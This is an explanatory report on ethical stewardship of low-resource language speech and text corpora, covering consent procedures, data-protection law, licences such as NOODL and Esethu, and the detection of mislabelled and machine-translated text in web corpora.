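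Collective ownership doesn't determine what the terms should be. Elikplim Sabblah, an adviser on AI policy in Ghana, told the same panel that proverbs and stories belong to the whole community, and concluded that data and models should be open to all. A community could reasonably choose that approach or a more restrictive one. But it can't consent on a member's behalf to the cloning of that person's voice. A community veto over sharing sacred stories is also much easier to justify than one over a woman donating recordings of herself describing her tomatoes.

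The critics are therefore right about most paid, spontaneous speech. A steward should release it only under terms that let someone refuse new uses. Unrestricted release is easier to defend for short, mundane sentences read by volunteers who have heard what voice cloning can do.

### What the law requires

A recording of an identifiable person is personal data under the laws of Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and the EU. These laws differ mainly in when a voice recording counts as biometric data, which gets stronger protection.

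| Law | When a voice gets stronger protection | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Data Protection Act 2019 | Biometric data is sensitive, and the definition includes voice recognition | The steward must be able to prove it; the explanation can be oral |
| Nigeria, Data Protection Act 2023 | When someone processes the voice to identify a person uniquely | Can be written, oral or electronic |
| South Africa, Protection of Personal Information Act 2013 | Biometric information is special, and the definition includes voice recognition | Must be voluntary, specific and informed; the steward must be able to prove it |
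| EU, General Data Protection Regulation 2016 | When someone processes the voice to identify a person uniquely | Must be explicit for sensitive data, and as easy to withdraw as to give |

All four laws protect data that reveals ethnic origin, as well as biometric data. A clip labelled as Dholuo, with the speaker's dialect and county, reveals a good deal about ethnicity. It is therefore safer to treat every recording in such a corpus as sensitive, even though a steward might argue, perhaps correctly, that the recordings are not biometric because training a speech recogniser doesn't identify anyone.

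These laws still apply to recordings in which numbers replace names if someone can still work out who is speaking. DhoNam's files give each speaker's sex, age group and county, and only four of its 59 speakers are in their fifties. A neighbour who knew that one of those four had taken part might need only a few seconds of audio to identify that person's recordings.

Kenya allows sensitive data to leave the country only with the person's consent and appropriate safeguards, so a Kenyan project that uses an American host should name the destination in its consent script. A German laboratory that downloads the files must follow EU law for its own use of them, even though the speakers live in Kenya. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, so European developers need to check which rules are in force.

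Payment can also undermine consent. The company behind Worldcoin gave people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their eyes. In 2025 Kenya's High Court held that the company had used these payments to induce consent, and ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data. Paying a speaker for hours of work is different, and Wanzare and colleagues set their rates above the minimum wage. A steward can reduce the risk by paying speakers the same amount regardless of which optional uses they refuse.

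None of these laws gives a language community the right to refuse on behalf of its members, and the South African and EU laws don't protect people who have died. A steward that wants to respect a community's authority or the wishes of a dead speaker has to write those protections into its own rules.

### Taking consent step by step

The steward should consult the community before recruiting anyone. People may want to exclude certain songs or ceremonies, or object to a particular kind of customer, and the plan is far easier to change before recording begins.

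The recruiter then explains the project in the speaker's own language before asking for an ID number. AfriVoices-KE briefed people and took questions, but it required them to read its terms before creating a profile. Written terms probably worked for most contributors, since 64% had been to college or university and only 2.6% had stopped at primary school. A project recruiting more farmers and older people needs a spoken version of the terms.

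Five things should be in the explanation:

- **Model training.** Software will learn patterns from the recordings, and no one will necessarily listen to them. A short demonstration of speech turning into text makes this much clearer.
- **Commercial use.** Companies may earn money from what they build, and the speaker should know whether any of it will come back.
- **Voice cloning.** Someone could make a computer voice that sounds like the speaker. The recruiter can play a cloned voice, with its owner's permission.
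- **Re-identification.** Friends, employers or officials may recognise the voice even without a name.
- **Withdrawal.** The steward can delete its own copy, but it can't reliably recall copies that others have made.

Next, the recruiter asks the speaker to explain the project back, because a signature would not reveal a misunderstanding. If the speaker says, for example, the recordings are for a radio programme, the recruiter should start again.

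The recruiter then asks about each optional use separately and records the answers as audio. The speaker should give a code instead of a name, because recordings of people stating their names would make it easy to identify every voice in the corpus. The steward stores this recording apart from the corpus, with the date, the language and the version of the script. The steward also attaches the speaker's choices to every clip, since a developer will probably never see the consent form.

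Finally, the speaker takes away a card or a voice message with the code, the choices and a phone number. AfriVoices-KE set up WhatsApp groups to support contributors after training, and a steward could announce proposed new uses in the same groups.

### A form for two hours of speech

Suppose Achieng, a farmer in Siaya, agrees to record two hours of spontaneous speech in Dholuo. If her answers average 55 seconds, she will record about 130 clips. At the AfriVoices-KE rate, she earns 4,000 shillings, about $31. The recruiter reads each statement aloud, and Achieng answers on the recording.

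| Statement | Achieng's answer |
|---|---|
| We will use your recordings to train software that turns Dholuo speech into text. If you say no, we will not record you. | Yes |
| Companies may use them in products that they sell. You will not receive a share of the sales. | Yes |
| Developers may use them to make computer voices. A voice could sound like you and say things you never said. | No |
| We will publish your sex, age group and county, but not your name. People who know you may still recognise you. | Yes, but leave out my county |
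| We will keep copies on computers in Kenya and the United States. | Yes |
| Please do not name other people or talk about their health or private business. We will delete any clip in which you do. | I understand |
| You can withdraw at any time. We will delete our copy and leave you out of later versions. We can't promise to remove your voice from other people's copies or from finished models. | I understand |
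| We may want to use your recordings in a new way. We will ask you first, and if we can't reach you, we will take that as a no. | Yes, call me |
| We will pay you 4,000 shillings for two accepted hours, whichever optional uses you refuse. | Yes |

Under the agreement, the steward must now remove the county from Achieng's entry, mark all 130 clips as unavailable for creating artificial voices, and leave them out of any collection it supplies for that purpose.

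A speaker may refuse to let her recordings be used to build a computer voice. If the steward releases everything under CC0 or CC BY, a label on her clips would be only a request, because neither licence forbids that use. The steward could put her recordings under stricter terms or leave them out. If it won't do either, it should remove the question from the consent form and tell her before she starts that it can't offer her that choice.

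## Choosing the licence

Achieng refused to let her recordings be used for computer voices, which rules out CC0 and CC BY. But she accepted commercial use, so a licence that bans it would be stricter than she asked for. Besides the standard Creative Commons licences, a steward can use a licence that lists forbidden uses, one that requires permission for every use, or a *tiered licence*, whose obligations depend on who the user is or where they are based.

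Licence terms are much easier to loosen than to tighten. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so a steward that starts with CC0 and regrets it can apply stricter terms only to later versions. A steward that is unsure should start with the stricter option. These licences can control training only where a developer needs permission to train on the data, and the law on this is unclear in some countries.

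### The Creative Commons licences

Under CC0, the steward gives up copyright and related rights, including the separate rights that European law grants in databases. Anyone can copy, change and sell the data without naming its source. Where the law doesn't let people give up a right, CC0 acts as a licence with no conditions. Okorie and Omino (2025) point out in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that this can happen in Europe with moral rights, such as an author's right to be named.

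CC BY allows the same uses, but users who share the data must credit the creator, keep the copyright notice, link to the licence and state any changes. Crediting thousands of speakers individually would be difficult, but the licence accepts any reasonable method, such as a link to a page of names. Most speech corpora replace speakers' names with numbers, so the steward is credited by name and the speakers are mentioned only as a group, if at all.

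CC BY-SA adds *share-alike*, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to release it on the same terms. A company can still clean up the recordings and keep the result to itself. Okorie and Omino looked at four projects by the Masakhane collective. MakerereNLP used CC BY-SA, and the other three used CC BY.

CC BY-NC-SA also forbids uses that are mainly for commercial advantage or payment. The restriction depends on the use, not the user, so a company can run a non-commercial experiment, but a university can't sell a transcription service. Many cases fall in between, such as a charity that charges clinics to cover its costs. Okorie and Omino note that the vague boundary has left users unsure and may have cost data creators income.

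A steward who releases data under the non-commercial licence CC BY-NC-SA can still earn money from it by selling separate permission for commercial use. Mozilla Data Collective's *NaijaVoices (Lanfrica Labs)* lists six datasets in Nigerian languages under this licence. On the page for one of them, *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages*, NaijaVoices tells commercial users to email for a waiver.

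Share-alike makes datasets harder to combine. A developer who merges a CC BY-SA set with a CC BY-NC-SA set can't lawfully publish the result, because the first licence requires the merged version to allow commercial use and the second requires it to forbid commercial use. CC0 and CC BY data can be merged with either set. A developer working with English could leave one set out, but for an underserved language those two sets may be the only ones available.

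### Forbidding particular uses or requiring permission

Responsible-use licences, often called RAIL, let anyone use the material for any purpose except those the licence lists. Tarkowski dates the idea to 2018. The BigScience collaboration released its language model under one of these licences, which forbids uses such as giving medical advice or impersonating people without their consent. Users who share the model also have to pass on the restrictions.

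This kind of licence would suit Achieng, since a steward could allow commercial speech recognition and forbid synthetic voices. But a list of forbidden uses written today will miss harmful uses that nobody has thought of yet. And because the same list applies to everyone, the licence doesn't require a rich company to give anything in return if its use is harmless.

Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence requires users to get permission from Te Hiku, as the data's guardian, and states that benefits should flow back to the people the data came from. According to the licence, simply open-sourcing their data would let Māori be "colonised digitally in the modern world". Because Te Hiku decides on each request, it can treat a voice-cloning company differently from a school and consider new uses as they arise. But someone has to answer every request, and developers can't know whether they may use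 the data until they ask. This kind of licence best suits a steward with permanent staff and a community it can consult. Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona has published a guide for other communities that want to write their own stewardship licence.

### NOODL clause by clause

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, is meant to keep the convenience of a standard licence while requiring more of users in rich countries. Its designers, Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria and Melissa Omino of Strathmore University in Nairobi, launched it in Dakar in September 2024, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. Omino directs CIPIT, a law centre, so its descriptions are close to the designers' own.

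Under the licence, a developing country is any country that the World Bank does not classify as high-income. CIPIT's summary, *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, defines a data recipient as a citizen and resident of such a country, but adds that the term may cover other people. A Kenyan student living in Berlin and an American living in Nairobi would both seem to fall outside the free tier. Seychelles is a harder case because it is an African country that the World Bank classifies as high-income.

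The licence gives users in developing countries a free and irrevocable right to use, change and share the data. The steward doesn't license privacy or publicity rights but agrees not to assert any that it holds. This promise doesn't affect Achieng's rights in her own voice, because those belong to her.

**Attribution.** Users must keep the creators' names and copyright notices. For projects with many contributors, the designers provide a "split sheet" for recording what each person did and agreeing on percentage shares at the start.

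NOODL's share-alike term requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use NOODL or a compatible licence. Users in developing countries must also check where a recipient is before sending data to a high-income country, although CIPIT states elsewhere in its summary that they can distribute adapted data only within the developing world. On either reading, a Kenyan developer couldn't put an improved version on a public website for anyone to download. A start-up that rents American cloud servers would also need to check whether storing the files there counts as an export.

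A user in a high-income country must provide the benefit the steward has specified before using the data, which could be money, computing time, training, or a share in the work of building the product. The licence sets no amount, and Tarkowski notes that the framework is not fully developed. If the steward has not specified a benefit, a careful user can't start, and others may assume they owe nothing.

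The licence ends automatically if a user breaks it, but resumes if the user fixes the breach within 30 days. It also ends if a developing country becomes a high-income one, though users there have five years to comply before they become liable.

NOODL has no general ban on commercial use, and Tarkowski emphasises that its main tool for redistribution is the benefit clause. But Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries can sell products made from the data only outside Africa and the developing world, and explicitly not to members of their own community. CIPIT gives the same account in its summary.

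If Okorie and Omino are right, a Nairobi start-up couldn't sell a Dholuo transcription app in Kenya, where nearly all of its customers would be. The rule may come from a reasonable worry, which Okorie raises in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, that communities end up paying for products built on their own data. But neither Okorie and Omino nor CIPIT describes a matching limit on American companies, so an American company that had provided a benefit could perhaps sell in Kenya when the local start-up couldn't. That would defeat the purpose of the licence. Until the designers clarify the rule, a start-up should get the steward's written permission to sell at home.

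### Datasets that use NOODL

NOODL was already in use for other datasets when Tarkowski described it in April 2026 as "a single license applied to a single dataset", meaning DhoNam. Mozilla Data Collective's site lists at least 16 releases under NOODL, covering at least 14 distinct datasets. Three of the releases are versions of one collection of translated sentences, the most recent being the Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Bamun-French Parallel Corpus 2.0* (2026). The earliest release, the institute's *Akoose-ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (2025), came out on 10 December 2025, ten days before DhoNam. The latest with a known date, the institute's *Bulu_ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (2026), came out on 7 April 2026.

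The Institute of African Digital Humanities is the steward of at least 13 of the 16 releases, most of them small datasets in languages of Cameroon and the Congo. NOODL has spread further than Tarkowski thought, but mainly because one organisation kept using it.

Several stewards have also added terms that are hard to reconcile with the licence. The institute's *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026) contains just over three hours of one man reading from a classic Bulu novel of 1939. The institute intends it for training and evaluating text-to-speech models. But the dataset's terms limit it to research, and forbid generative AI, modification and copying without the owner's explicit permission. They also forbid training models that imitate the speaker, as a text-to-speech model trained on one voice normally does. The same terms cover the institute's *Mvele_ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (2026), which has 366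 clips and a table of words and sentences.

Amara Hub says its Ugandan radio clips are for research and non-commercial use, a limit that NOODL doesn't contain. The Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence forbids re-sharing DhoNam, although NOODL is designed to allow sharing. The DhoNam page is also weaker than the licence on the most important point, because it only "encourages" users in developed countries to form partnerships that help Dholuo speakers, and suggests language-learning apps, translation tools, scholarships and support for community businesses. An American company could reasonably conclude that such help is optional.

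These additions may still be enforceable. Mozilla Data Collective lets uploaders set their own conditions and holds downloaders to a contract. NOODL's ban on extra restrictions applies to people who receive the data, so a steward can probably add its own. But a developer who knows NOODL and sees its label will misjudge what is allowed. A steward that wants research use only would do better with CC BY-NC-SA, and one that wants a benefit from foreign companies should state exactly what that benefit is.

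### Esethu and the isiXhosa corpus

During the NOODL consultation, Lelapa AI, a South African research company, argued that the licence should distinguish between Africa and everywhere else, because power also differs greatly within the developing world. It then wrote a licence that does so. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes the terms, which combine two existing tools. Anyone can use the data for research under CC BY-NC-SA. Commercial users must request a separate licence and pay a fee, which the steward waives for African organisations.

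A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but Africans hold the largest share of it. The ownership test helps founders who have moved abroad. The headquarters requirement seems intended to exclude foreign companies' local offices, though a multinational could argue that its Kenyan subsidiary has its own headquarters in Nairobi. Such a subsidiary may find it easier to pass NOODL's test, which is based on citizenship and residence.

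Esethu's commercial agreement requires all income to fund more isiXhosa data or, if the partners agree, data in other African languages. This makes its benefit clause much more definite than NOODL's. Speakers gain through future paid work and better technology, but receive no dividend on recordings they have already made.

The first corpus under the licence, ViXSD, has about 10 hours of isiXhosa in 395 recordings. Four men and four women read articles from a South African government magazine, mostly on laptops at home. To see whether the data was useful, Rajab and colleagues trained Meta's MMS model further on nearly eight hours of speech from four of the speakers and tested it on 40 minutes from two others.

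| Model | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMS, 102-language version, before training on ViXSD | 35.6% | 6.6% |
| MMS, version for over 1,100 languages, before training on ViXSD | 37.2% | 6.8% |
| 102-language version after 5 passes through the data | 33.5% | 5.8% |
| After 10 passes | 31.0% | 5.2% |
| After 15 passes | 32.1% | 5.2% |

This is a decent gain from so little speech, and it carried over to voices the model had not heard during training. But the test was small, and both test speakers read from the same magazine, so we can't tell how well the model would handle a phone call. The best figure probably makes the model look slightly better than it is, because it is the best of three results on the same 26 recordings. The experiment is also evidence about the recordings, not the licence, because the model would have improved just as much if Lelapa had released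 them under CC0.

Rajab and colleagues base their case for the licence itself on a projection that fees will pay for new recordings and expand the corpus from 10 hours to 893 in a year. Their stated assumptions don't support this. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the first dataset's cost and rises by 20% each quarter. That adds up to about 16% of the original cost over twelve months, enough for less than two more hours at the same price. They report no actual fee income, so it's too early to say whether Esethu's fees can pay for any growth.

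### Who may do what

Suppose five organisations want the same speech corpus, four to sell speech recognition and the fifth, a German university, to publish research. Under CC0, CC BY, CC BY-SA or a responsible-use licence, all five have the same rights. Under the Kaitiakitanga licence, all five must ask Te Hiku for permission. The other three licences lead to very different results.

| User | CC BY-NC-SA | NOODL | Esethu |
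|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi start-up selling in Kenya | Needs a commercial waiver | Owes no benefit, but the right to sell in Kenya is in doubt | Must ask for a commercial licence, with no fee |
| Indian firm selling in India | Needs a commercial waiver | Owes no benefit, but the right to sell in India is in doubt | Must ask and pay |
| Chinese laboratory selling worldwide | Needs a commercial waiver | Owes no benefit while China is below the high-income group; sales in developing countries are in doubt | Must ask and pay |
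| German university publishing research | Free | Must first provide the benefit the steward names | Free |
| US laboratory selling worldwide | Needs a commercial waiver | Must first provide the benefit the steward names | Must ask and pay |

NOODL offers the Chinese laboratory better terms than the German university, while Esethu offers the university better terms. Tarkowski considers NOODL's Chinese exemption a flaw because China, like the United States, is home to major AI companies, and he would expect the licence to treat the two countries alike.

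The exemption may not last. The World Bank revises its income groups every July. Its July 2025 list classed China as upper-middle-income, but China's income per person was only a few hundred dollars below the high-income threshold of $13,935. A year or two of growth, or a stronger yuan, could push it over the threshold, so a steward should check the current list whenever a Chinese developer asks for data. If China is reclassified as high-income, developers who already have the data will still be protected for the five-year grace period, which is a long time in AI.

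### Funders that require open licences

Grant conditions may determine the licence before the steward has considered any of this. Tarkowski writes that funders typically require CC0, and he reports Okorie's view that they have enormous power over how people share African datasets. Maseno University notes that giving data to foreign companies for no economic return may have little appeal for communities with a history of exploitation.

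Judging by the large projects, funders more often require an open licence of some kind than CC0 specifically. The Kenyan corpus that the Gates Foundation funded uses CC BY, as do most of the Masakhane projects that Okorie and Omino examined. The LINGUA Africa programme asks for openly licensed resources. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces a collection of African speech under an open licence and emphasises that the African partners still own what they collected. As owners, those partners can release the recordings again on other terms, but they can't stop anyone who already has the open version from using it under the open licence.

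Requiring an open licence of any kind, though, can be as much of an obstacle as requiring CC0 for a steward that wants a tiered licence. The widely used Open Definition, which the Open Knowledge Foundation maintains, doesn't allow an open licence to discriminate between groups of users or charge them a fee. NOODL requires one group of users to provide a benefit, which can be money, so a funder that follows this definition would reject the licence.

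Funders have good reasons to prefer open terms. They want many developers to use what they paid for, and they know that grantees often close when the money runs out. If a steward has shut down, nobody can name or accept the benefit that NOODL requires from users in high-income countries, and those users could be locked out permanently. Anyone who needed a commercial waiver under CC BY-NC-SA would face the same problem.

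Okorie and Omino ask funders to let grantees choose from a range of licences. That seems right if funders also ask for a fallback. For example, a grant agreement could let a steward use NOODL on the condition that the data moves to CC BY if the steward closes without a successor. Contributors would have to agree to this at the start. The move to CC BY wouldn't suit recordings like Achieng's, which would need a responsible-use licence.

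A strict rule can also leave funders with less data to share, because the realistic alternative to a tiered licence is sometimes no release. Rajab and colleagues cite an earlier project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The team never released them because no existing licence would have benefited the people who created them.

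### Do tiered terms enclose the commons?

When Okorie, Omino and their colleagues began to argue for a new licence, some of the resistance came from supporters of open data, who feared it would fence off a commons that everyone had been able to share. They also objected that open licences work partly because nobody has to negotiate, and that every additional licence makes data harder to find, understand and combine. Okorie and Omino accept that another licence could confuse people, but don't think this justifies leaving an unfair system in place.

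They mainly argue that equal terms produce unequal results. In their fictional example, a team builds a corpus in 20 African languages. The funder releases it under CC0, a large technology company turns it into a translation tool, and the schools and start-ups that contributed can't afford the tool. In *The NOODL license*, Omino adds that places with more capacity will build tools faster, which reduces African developers to data collectors. Tarkowski thinks that foreign products could take over a market before local developers can use the same data.

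Okorie and Omino also draw on a South African case about copyright and blind readers. The Constitutional Court held that the law could not require everyone to get permission as if all readers were in the same position, because the requirement was especially hard on people who can't read print. The case supports the general principle that equal rules can be unfair, but NOODL adds a barrier for people with an advantage instead of removing one for people at a disadvantage, as the court did. The added barrier helps African developers only if the benefits reach them or their competitors slow down.

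The fictional team is based on conversations with African researchers and developers between 2019 and 2024, so it is better evidence of what people fear than of what companies have done. The Kenyan corpus is a real example. Meta used the recordings in its multilingual speech recogniser, while a lone developer used them, on the same CC BY terms, to make one small Dholuo model. Meta had far more capacity, but it gave its models away, so the developer can use those too. Unequal capacity does the most harm when the stronger party keeps the product closed or charges more than local people can pay.

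The charge of enclosure is weak when a steward creates new recordings. Nobody had access to DhoNam before its speakers made it, so attaching conditions to it takes nothing from anyone. Paul Keller, Tarkowski's colleague at Open Future, also sees such experiments as attempts to protect the commons in difficult circumstances. Neither he nor Tarkowski is neutral, because Open Future has long argued for this approach, and the Mozilla Foundation, which helped pay for DhoNam, commissioned Tarkowski's report. The charge would be much stronger against a steward that took data people were already sharing freely and released the next version under NOODL.

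The better criticism is that NOODL's terms don't fit its justification. If the problem is that some users have far more money and computing power than others, the terms should depend on those resources. NOODL sets them by country, so it charges a German doctoral student and exempts a Chinese technology giant. A threshold based on size would be more accurate. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separately. A steward could set a much lower limit and keep an exemption for African firms. Checking a company's revenue takes more work than checking its address, but a steward that intends to negotiate a benefit has to find out who the user is anyway. Okorie and Omino describe geography as only one option and suggest that different sectors might need different terms.

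What a stricter licence can achieve also depends on what other data is available. A developer who dislikes DhoNam's terms can use the Mozilla Foundation's Common Voice, which has 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0, although volunteers had validated only 30 of them. AfriVoices-KE, which requires only attribution, and WAXAL also include Dholuo. DhoNam has only 51 hours, so its steward can't demand much from developers. The steward of the only good corpus in a language can demand more, but fewer companies may want to build a product in that language.

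## Finding mistranslated, mislabelled and machine-made text

A corpus can have sound consent forms and a suitable licence and still be mostly in the wrong language. This contamination can happen without an attacker. Software that sorts web pages by language mislabels some of them, website owners machine-translate their pages to attract visitors, and people use chatbots to write articles in languages they can't read. Test questions also leak into training data, which makes models look better than they are. Bad text gets into speech pools too, when projects take sentences from a faulty text collection and pay people to record them.

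### Why an accurate identifier can build a wrong corpus

Developers who want web text usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They sort the pages with a *language identifier*, a small model that guesses each page's language from short sequences of letters. When a language is rare online, most of the pages collected for it can be in other languages, even if nearly all of the identifier's guesses are right.

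Suppose a language identifier accepts 95% of pages in the target language and one in 1,000 of the others. On a test set with 1,000 pages of each kind, it would accept 950 correct pages and one wrong one. Its *precision*, the share of accepted pages that are correct, would be 99.9%.

Now suppose a developer runs it on 100 million web pages, of which only 1,000 are in the target language. It accepts the same 950 correct pages, but also one in 1,000 of the other 99,999,000, or about 100,000 wrong ones. Precision falls below 1%. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, give the general formula, in which *x* is the target language's true share of the crawl and recall is the share of its pages that the identifier accepts:

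precision = (*x* × recall) / (*x* × recall + (1 − *x*) × false positive rate)

| Target language's share of the crawl | Correct pages accepted | Wrong pages accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 950,000 | 99,000 | 90.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,000 | 99,900 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | 99,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 950 | 99,999 | 0.9% |

To reach 90% precision in the last row, the identifier could wrongly accept only about one page in a million.

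The false positive rate varies widely between languages. It is low for a language with its own script and much higher for one with a large, closely related neighbour, because the identifier mislabels the neighbour's pages as the smaller language. Penedo and colleagues found that the neighbour's text sometimes made up more than 90% of the smaller language's corpus.

### Filtering with word lists

Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL built FineWeb2, a 20-terabyte collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages, from Common Crawl. To catch text that language-identification software had mislabelled, they listed words for each language that are rare in all the others. A word qualified if more than 85% of its appearances in a multilingual reference collection were in that language. They then took 10,000 documents per language and used the share containing none of the listed words as a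 contamination score. About a third of some 1,900 languages scored above 10%, and for those languages they removed the documents without a listed word.

The score is a rough measure of how much of a corpus is wrong. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, shares so much vocabulary with English that its word list was short, and the filter removed genuine pages. The researchers recovered pages whose web addresses contained terms such as "naija" or "pidgin".

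To test the filter properly, they asked native speakers to label 2,000 random documents in each of three languages.

| Language | Precision before filtering | Precision after | Genuine documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The Gilaki percentages work out to 42 genuine documents out of 2,000. The filter cut the total to 147 and kept 40 of the 42, but nearly three-quarters of what remained still wasn't Gilaki. The filter barely helped with Moroccan Arabic, which Penedo and colleagues attribute to poor coverage of the language in the identifier's training data. They could have required more listed words per document, at the risk of losing more genuine text.

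### Audits of Yiddish and Slovak

Researchers have known about these problems for years. In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues checked 205 web corpora by hand and found that at least 15 had no usable text. Two audits from 2026 examine a single language in much more depth.

*MAMELOSHNLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used collection of web text in 101 languages. Only 42.2% of its 143,708 pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% were machine translations, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. The remaining 6.2% were mostly short fragments, mixed-language pages and small, uncatalogued sites.

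To find the Hebrew, they trained a classifier on sentences from the Yiddish and Hebrew Wikipedias. On 50,030 pages whose web addresses indicated the language, the classifier agreed with the address 99.6% of the time. To find the machine translations, they examined the sites instead of the prose, because a gambling site published in dozens of languages is unlikely to employ a Yiddish writer. In samples of 50 sites each, the suspect sites averaged 25 language editions and the genuine outlets averaged fewer than one.

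The researchers had not used vocabulary to sort the sites, so it provided an independent check. Yiddish has many everyday words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin, and these made up 10.2% of content words on the known Yiddish sites but only 3.6% on the suspect ones. This is good evidence that the sorting worked. The true share of machine translation may be higher, since a genuine Yiddish outlet can publish machine translations too.

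Slovak has five million speakers and far more text online. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 read-only access to the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. They asked it to look for systematic faults without telling it which to expect. The agent turned each suspected fault into a rule for selecting documents, such as taking every page on a particular domain. A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing which rule had selected them.

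Three runs, costing less than $3 each, produced seven distinct rules. The largest fault was a machine-generated content farm of 1.4 million pages, with 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. It made up 38.7% of the Slovak pages in one crawl from early 2023. The farm passed all of FineWeb2's filters because the language identifier classified its pages as Slovak with high confidence and the pages weren't near-copies of each other. The speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled farm pages defective, compared with 2 of 25 documents drawn at random.

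The labels supported six of the seven rules. The seventh selected pages that the agent believed were machine-translated, and the speaker called only 1 in 14 of them defective. But a document counted as defective only if it was junk or wasn't properly Slovak, so a fluent machine translation would have passed, and the low rate isn't evidence that people wrote those pages.

Šuppa and colleagues found faults more efficiently than with the agent by giving the same model 300 documents about which the language identifier was relatively unsure. This produced four confirmed rules for $1.03, while no agent run produced more than three. The rules are probably the most useful result. They run over the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds without an AI model, so a steward could rerun them on every new release. A native speaker with a list of source websites could write similar rules for a small pool.

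### Spotting machine translation from the text alone

Both audits relied heavily on where a page came from. A steward who receives unlabelled text from a partner doesn't have that information, and judging from the words alone is much harder. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 could tell human translations from machine translations. In Swahili, the models recognised 73% to 83% of the human translations but only 14% to 46% of the machine translations. In Afrikaans, they recognised 23% to 33% of the machine translations. Showing them six labelled examples first didn't reliably help. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

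Detection rates like these make a poor filter. On the conversational Swahili test, Claude correctly identified 37% of machine translations and 83% of human ones. If a Swahili collection had 1,000 documents, 300 of them machine translations, a filter with those rates would remove 111 machine translations and 119 human documents. More than half of the discarded documents would be good, and about a quarter of the remaining ones would still be machine translations.

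Classifiers trained to detect machine translation were very accurate on translation systems and subjects they had seen in training, but missed far more machine translations from unfamiliar ones. They did better on passages of up to 300 tokens, typically two to five sentences, than on single sentences. Yemanberhan and colleagues also found that bad translations were easier to recognise than good ones, so the machine translations that a filter misses will tend to be fluent.

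Fluent text does less harm to a model's grammar, but it can still be false. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes OKA, a group that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles and automates most of the job with language models. One draft, about the La Bourdonnaye family of France, cited a specific page of a book. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, found nothing about the family on that page, an error that a reviewer checking only the language would have missed.

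It is worth asking suppliers whether they used a translation tool or a chatbot, and keeping their answers in the provenance record. Some will lie or forget, but those with no reason to hide it will usually say so, and asking takes very little effort.

### The small Wikipedias

Wikipedia matters much more to a small language's data than to English data. In 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. If a small language's Wikipedia edition is bad, a large part of its available text is bad too.

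Greenlandic Wikipedia is the best-known case. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue it, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who didn't know the language. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, non-speakers had filled much of the site using translation tools, which produced meaningless words and absurd claims. In 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close it. A committee member explained, in a statement reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, although the language has roughly 60,000 speakers. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The machine-made text came first from experimental machine translators for Greenlandic and later from tools such as Google Translate.

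The underlying problem seems to be the lack of Greenlandic editors. Large Wikipedias also receive machine-made articles, but they have thousands of people who can recognise and delete them. Closing the Greenlandic edition prevents new nonsense but doesn't remove old pages from the crawls that developers already hold.

Other editions may have similar problems. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions. These numbers are much rougher than the Yiddish ones. The African figures are the volunteers' informed guesses. The Inuktitut figure counts a page even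 if only part of it was machine-translated, so it doesn't mean that machines produced two-thirds of the text.

Text written by people can also be mislabelled. Penedo and colleagues noticed that their pipeline had collected two terabytes of text labelled as Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online. Most of it was English and German. A filter that looked for common Dagbani words should have caught this, but the researchers had taken those words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had pasted in English articles to translate later, so the list was full of English. After they cleaned the source and made a new list, the filter removed more than 99% of the text. They suspect that the same untranslated articles had also led the language identifier to mislabel the text, since developers often train identifiers on Wikipedia.

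### The predicted feedback loop

Many people fear a downward spiral for small languages, in which people publish bad machine translations, developers train models on them, the models translate even worse, and people publish the results. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the last one.

The Yiddish audit measured the first two steps, finding machine translations that were online and had entered a corpus that developers use. Katz and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that such text affects models. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to translate 5,287 English sentences into Yiddish and counted the words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin. These made up 6.2% of content words in the human versions but only 1.6% in Llama's. The model often used Germanic words instead, for example for "family" and "face". A common automatic score for translation quality barely reflected the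 difference, so a developer who relied on it could miss the problem.

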